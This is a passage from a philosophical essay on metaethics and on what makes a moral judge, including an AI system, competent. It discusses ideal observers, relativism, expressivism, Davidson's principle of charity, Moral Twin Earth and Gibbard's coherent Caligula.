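On this theory, a judge is competent to the extent that its verdicts are close to the ideal observer's. The vegetarian and the hunter could both fall short, since she may never have imagined what the hunt means to the villagers and he may never have imagined what the bear feels. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory as an explanation of how people can really disagree about morality. The vegetarian and the hunter are both making claims about how the same ideal observer would react, not just reporting their own reactions.

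But ideal observers may disagree with each other. Suppose that full information and impartiality would settle 200 of the 300 cases on which the vegetarian and the hunter disagree. Observers could then, in principle, score a judge against one standard on 900 of the 1,000 cases. On the last 100, the idealised vegetarian would still condemn what the idealised hunter accepts. Firth defined moral terms by how *any* ideal observer would react, so neither reaction could make a verdict correct. Choosing one of the two ideal observers would bring back the value difference that the theory was supposed to remove.

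### Relativism and expressivism

In *Is Morality Relative?*, Garnett says he used to think moral judgements could be true or false only relative to a culture. The alternative seemed to require believing that you possess the one true morality, which struck him as arrogant. That worry is understandable, but a moral realist can be humble, because someone who thinks there are moral facts can also think they have got many of them wrong.

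If relativism is true, some claims that seem to contradict each other are compatible. Horgan and Timmons give the example of two people who argue about whether "the national president" is a crook. If they are talking about the presidents of different countries, both can be right. Similarly, a relativist could say that the hunt is wrong by the vegetarian's standard and permissible by the hunter's, and that there is no further fact about whether it is wrong.

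On this view, competence is always relative to a standard, and the relativist has to say whose. If the standard is the judge's own, the careful system described earlier is right 95% of the time. If it is the observer's, the vegetarian's 68% rate of agreement with the system already measures its competence by the only standard that applies, so competence is no different from agreement.

Whether a relativist can call Benjamin Lay a better judge of slavery than his Quaker neighbours depends on which part of their standard counts. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* describes a form of anti-realism on which acts are right or wrong ultimately because some of our *fundamental* judgements permit or forbid them. On this theory, if the Quakers' belief that all people are equal before God was more fundamental than their acceptance of slavery, Lay applied their standard better than they did. But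 if they had consistently rejected equality as well, he could not have been right by their standard.

Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold that someone who calls the hunt wrong is expressing disapproval of it more than describing it. In Gibbard's later version, the person is expressing something like a plan not to take part. On this view, calling a judge competent partly describes the judge as careful and well informed and partly endorses how the judge reaches its verdicts.

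Expressivists have worked hard to avoid the conclusion that competence is just agreement, which their view seems to imply. In his *quasi-realism*, Blackburn tries to show that people who only express attitudes can still talk sensibly about moral truth and error. The vegetarian can say that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Blackburn treats this as an ordinary moral claim that expresses her disapproval of cruelty in all situations, including an imaginary one in which everyone, herself included, approves of it. She can also admit that she may be wrong about bears, because she can imagine changing her mind after becoming better informed or more sympathetic.

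In *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Kurth defends another distinction that Gibbard wants to draw. If a friend makes a plan on the advice of someone he had good reason to trust, you can think that the plan makes sense and also that it is mistaken, because he chose a bad adviser. The vegetarian could likewise think that the careful system drew sensible conclusions from what hunters taught it, and also that its verdict on the bear is wrong. On Gibbard's theory, she can credit the system with good reasoning without endorsing its verdict, but she can't call it a good moral judge, all things considered, without taking a moral position.

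Lu (2026) points out in *Meta-ethics and AI* that AI systems create a difficulty for expressivism. If moral judgements express emotions or desires, a system without emotions or desires can't make any. It could keep printing acceptable verdicts without ever judging that something was wrong. This is a good objection to calling such a system a moral judge in the full sense, but it doesn't affect what the theory says about the observer. The vegetarian has attitudes even if the system doesn't, and she can endorse the way it sorts cases. Gibbard's version of expressivism may also be easier to extend to machines than one based on feelings, since an AI agent might have something like a plan without feeling anything.

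### Could a judge share nothing with us?

All four theories assume that we can tell when somebody is making a moral judgement. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that being able to tell already requires a good deal of agreement.

Suppose a linguist visits a community whose language nobody has translated. The people there call some acts, including theft, "blick", and she wonders whether the word means "wrong". Perhaps it does and they think theft is wrong, or perhaps it means "admirable" and they admire theft. What they say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and she doesn't know either.

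Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The linguist should assume that the speakers are mostly right, as far as she can tell, and choose the translation that makes them so. If they call theft, murder and betrayal blick, and are ashamed when caught doing blick things, the word probably means something like "wrong". If she then discovers that they also consider it blick to whistle after dark, she can say that they disagree with her about whistling, but only because the translation fits so much else. If they called rescuing children blick, praised murder, and felt no shame about anything blick, she would have no reason to think the word had anything to do with morality.

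Davidson first made this argument about beliefs in general and later extended it to values. The principle of charity is the kind of extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer needs, because it can rule out a judge that approves of cruelty and gets every case backwards. If a system disagreed with the vegetarian on all 1,000 cases, she should suspect that someone had swapped the labels "wrong" and "permissible", and once she corrected them, the system would agree with her every time.

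So the argument requires the verdicts, reasons and reactions to fit together well enough for an interpreter to make sense of them, but it doesn't set a minimum agreement rate. Some philosophers think even Davidson asked for too much agreement. Richard Grandy proposed in 1973 that interpreters should look for beliefs that would be understandable in the speaker's position, whether or not they are true. On this view, a visitor to Lay's Pennsylvania could translate the slaveholders' moral words quite easily, because the slaveholders' upbringing and profits explain why they went so wrong about slavery.

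The argument also leaves open whether the shared beliefs are true. It shows only that an observer who can recognise a judge as a moral judge has already found some beliefs in common with it. A realist can accept this and still worry that the judge and the observer are making the same mistakes.

### Learning a value word from the outside

John McDowell reached a related conclusion in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). He discussed words like "courageous" and "cruel", which philosophers call *thick concepts* because they describe and evaluate an act at the same time.

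His opponents thought the two parts were separable. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* illustrates their view with Gibbard's imaginary tribe, the Kumi, who have the word "gopa". The Kumi first notice that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger and conclude that the act is gopa. Then they glory in it. A visitor who found the glorying repulsive could still learn exactly which acts are gopa.

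McDowell argued that if such a separation were always possible, an outsider could master any value word without even trying to understand why people care about it. Croom uses "courageous" to show why this seems wrong. If courage is defined as strength and determination in the face of conflict, the definition fits a man who wants to read in a room full of crying babies and slaps each one to keep it quiet, but nobody would call him courageous. The definition could require *appropriate* determination, but then the outsider would have to make an evaluation to know what counts as appropriate.

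The word "competent" seems to work the same way when people apply it to moral judges. An outsider who knew only which judges the vegetarian called competent, and not why she cared about animals, would have trouble predicting whether she would call the next judge competent. A list of descriptive features, such as consistency and factual accuracy, would help only partly.

Blackburn replied to McDowell that a reaction can be hard to predict without being a response to any special feature of the world. The things people find funny may have nothing in common except that people laugh at them. This is a reasonable point about what value words refer to, but it leaves McDowell's claim about learning them mostly intact, because someone with no sense of humour would still have trouble predicting which new jokes people will find funny.

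Language models look like a counterexample, because they often apply words like "courageous" to new cases as people would, though it is doubtful that they care about courage. A follower of McDowell could answer that the models learned the word from text in which people explain what they admire and why, not from a list of descriptive similarities. McDowell also asked only that the outsider make sense of a community's admiration, not share it. If a model can make sense of that admiration, like the atheist expert on church law, it has the understanding his argument requires, and it could still have any values or none.

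The argument also allows that the community can be wrong. McGinn explains in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* that McDowell rejects the idea that people's inclinations determine how to apply a rule correctly in a new case. A judge may need to understand the outlook behind "cruel" to see what is cruel, and may then see that the community has been applying the word wrongly.

An evaluator must also decide which outlook to enter. *Who are we?* (2015), a note on Wittgenstein, observes that we can teach each other words because we share interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what, and then asks who "we" are. A vegetarian and a hunter both know how to use "cruel". The vegetarian applies it to a bear hunt and the hunter doesn't, though each could predict fairly well what the other would say. They probably have enough in common to teach each other the word, but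 not enough to agree on whether the hunt is cruel.

### Disagreement between worlds

Even if moral judgement requires shared ground, people with very different moral standards may still be talking about the same thing. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have argued this since the early 1990s, using a thought experiment called *Moral Twin Earth*.

It adapts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". When we say that water is H₂O and they say it isn't, we don't disagree, because we are talking about different liquids.

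*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a case in which people on Earth apply "good" to whatever produces the most happiness, while their twins on Moral Twin Earth apply it to choices that they could will as a universal law. In both places, the word guides people's decisions and feelings in the same way. Suppose somebody can save five people by killing one innocent person. People on Earth say that this would be good, and their twins say that it wouldn't.

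"Good" doesn't seem to work like "water". If it did, we and our moral twins would both be right, but about different things. According to *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), intuitively, we disagree with our twins about the killing, while nobody thinks we disagree with Putnam's twins about water.

Horgan and Timmons were arguing against realists such as Richard Boyd and David Brink. On their reading of Boyd, a moral word refers to whatever natural property causally regulates how people use it. In their 1996 version, perfect reflection would lead all humans to one moral theory and all Martians to another. The two species meet, trade and learn each other's languages. Horgan and Timmons think the humans and Martians would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about right and wrong. They call a theory *chauvinistic* if it rules this out by tying the meaning of moral words too closely to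 one group's use of them.

The charge also applies to a tempting mistake in evaluation. If the vegetarian said that a judge with the hunter's values wasn't making moral judgements at all, she would be building her own standard into the meaning of "moral".

Horgan and Timmons also describe a real dispute between Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick. Nozick thought it morally impermissible for governments to spend money on welfare, and Putnam thought Nozick's premises about property rights had too little support. Both had thought hard about the question and knew the relevant facts. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the two probably had different moral standards, and that more reflection wouldn't have led them to agree. Yet it would be odd to say that they weren't really disagreeing, or that one of them must have been bad at moral reasoning.

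Other philosophers have defended realism against Moral Twin Earth. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example leaves out too much and loses its force when someone fills in the details. Levy also argues, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, that the example fails. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who would accept that the two communities don't disagree, even if it seems to us that they do.

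If those critics are right, each community could be perfectly competent about its own subject, and it would make no sense to ask which of them judges better. But suppose a hospital employed one doctor from each planet, and they had to decide together whether to kill one patient to save five. They couldn't both get their way, and telling them that they meant different things by "good" wouldn't help. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* suggests a compromise in which one is a realist about moral judgements and an expressivist about the final "ought" before someone acts. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) similarly grants that a modest sort of realism is easy to establish, but adds that many realists wanted more, namely facts that would settle what to do.

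Moral Twin Earth therefore counts against requiring moral judges to share a moral theory, but it doesn't show that they could have nothing in common. The Martians have institutions much like ours and use moral words to guide action, as we do. They presumably also agree with us about most ordinary cases, since someone who judges acts by their effect on happiness and someone who judges them by universal laws will both condemn robbing a stranger for fun.

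Horgan and Timmons discuss what everyone who has moral concepts might share, and find very little that could settle a dispute. Everyone may accept that if an act is wrong, all things considered, one ought not to do it. That helps to identify "wrong" as a moral word, so the vegetarian and the hunter can disagree about the same subject, but it doesn't settle whether to shoot the bear.

### The coherent Caligula

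Gibbard invented a more extreme judge, the *ideally coherent Caligula*, named after the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty. This Caligula wants other people to suffer as much as possible. His beliefs about the world are accurate, his values are consistent, and he never makes a mistake in applying them. Gibbard used the example to argue against the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's attempt to derive moral requirements from what it takes to be a consistent agent.

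Caligula would do very well on a coherence test, because rewording a case would never confuse him. It is much less clear whether he is a competent judge with bad values or an incompetent one.

*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post about the philosopher Sharon Street's debate with Ronald Dworkin, sets out three positions on a fully coherent Caligula who values torturing children. Kantians think no such person could exist. Realists think he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values. Humeans, including Street, think he could exist and could have a reason to torture.

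In Street's view, what somebody has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values. Caligula makes no mistake by that measure, so in this report's terms he has a value difference with everybody else and an error rate of zero. That sounds monstrous, but Street isn't recommending torture, and our own values still give us excellent reasons to lock him up.

She also thinks such cases seem impossible or absurd partly because people don't imagine them in enough detail. One of her examples, from Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that if he starts to care when Tuesday arrives, he is in conflict with himself, since on Monday he schedules an operation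 for the next day that he will then bitterly regret. That man isn't a good example of a coherent agent. To test whether coherence is enough, we have to imagine someone whose strange values do fit together, and that person would be very unlike anyone we know.

Street also uses Caligula to argue against realism. Evolution shaped our values by favouring ones that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. If moral facts are independent of this process, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them. Caligula's values are coherent too, as are those of a man who cares only about counting blades of grass. Street concludes that if realism is true, we are probably as hopeless as they are at recognising what matters.

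*Moral Lottery* (2011) objects to the odds in this argument. In a real lottery, we know that each ticket has the same tiny chance because we know how the draw works. We have no such reason to think that every possible moral system is equally likely to be true. Someone can reasonably think it far more likely that suffering is bad than that only grass matters.

This is a fair reply to the claim that we are *probably* wrong, but it won't help an observer who wants a neutral standard. We assign low odds to Caligula's system because we already think suffering is bad, and he could assign low odds to ours for the opposite reason. *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism* describes a similar standoff. Dworkin thought we should accept objective morality because the alternative is to tolerate genocide, while Street thinks we should reject it because of realism's sceptical problems.

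Haas and colleagues' definition of moral competence also requires a moral standard to settle whether Caligula is competent. He responds to a morally relevant consideration, the child's pain, but counts it in favour of the act. He fails the definition because his outputs aren't appropriate, and one has to reject his values to say so.

Davidson's argument suggests another answer, that Caligula isn't a moral judge at all. If he calls an act "right" whenever it causes agony, an interpreter could reasonably translate his word as "what I want". Similarly, someone who plays chess brilliantly in order to lose is better described as an excellent player of a different game than as a poor chess player with unusual tastes. But if Caligula feels guilty when he spares someone, blames others for kindness and argues that they ought to change, he uses his words the way we use moral words, and Horgan and Timmons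 could reasonably say that he disagrees with us about morality.

He might also know which acts are wrong and not care. A realist could then call him a competent moral judge and a terrible man. An evaluator who only asked him to sort acts into "wrong" and "permissible", and didn't watch what he did afterwards, would give him a perfect score.

### Shared ground with whom?

Lu grants that humans and a future AI with its own ethics might agree on few moral claims. This disagreement wouldn't disprove universal moral truths, because either side could be badly mistaken. Lu would say that an AI has its own ethics if it can reason about moral principles, form intentions based on them, and revise them when they conflict. None of these abilities requires the AI to reach any particular verdict.

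But somebody has to decide that the principles are *moral* ones. A system that derived, followed and revised principles for arranging furniture would have the same three abilities. To tell the two systems apart, an observer has to look at what the principles are about and how each system uses them. Lu's proposal therefore reduces how much an AI has to agree with its observers, perhaps by a lot, but probably not to zero.

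Requiring some shared ground is different from requiring agreement with a particular observer. English speakers must share much of their vocabulary with one another, but they don't all have to match any particular speaker's vocabulary. Similarly, a moral judge may need to recognise that pain, promises and fairness matter, without having to give the vegetarian's verdict on the bear.

Two judges could each agree with an observer enough to count as moral judges and still disagree with each other on most cases. Davidson never gave a number for how much agreement is needed, but suppose a judge had to match the observer on at least 600 of 1,000 cases. Two judges could each match her on exactly 600, and have only 200 of those cases in common. On each of the other 800, one judge agrees with her and the other doesn't. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the judges contradict each other on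 all 800.

Moral competence may still require some verdicts, such as condemning torture for fun. But requiring more verdicts can lead observers to dismiss people who disagree with them. Many of Lay's neighbours would have thought it obvious that a respectable Quaker could own slaves. If they had made agreement on this a condition of moral competence, they could have dismissed Lay without hearing his argument.
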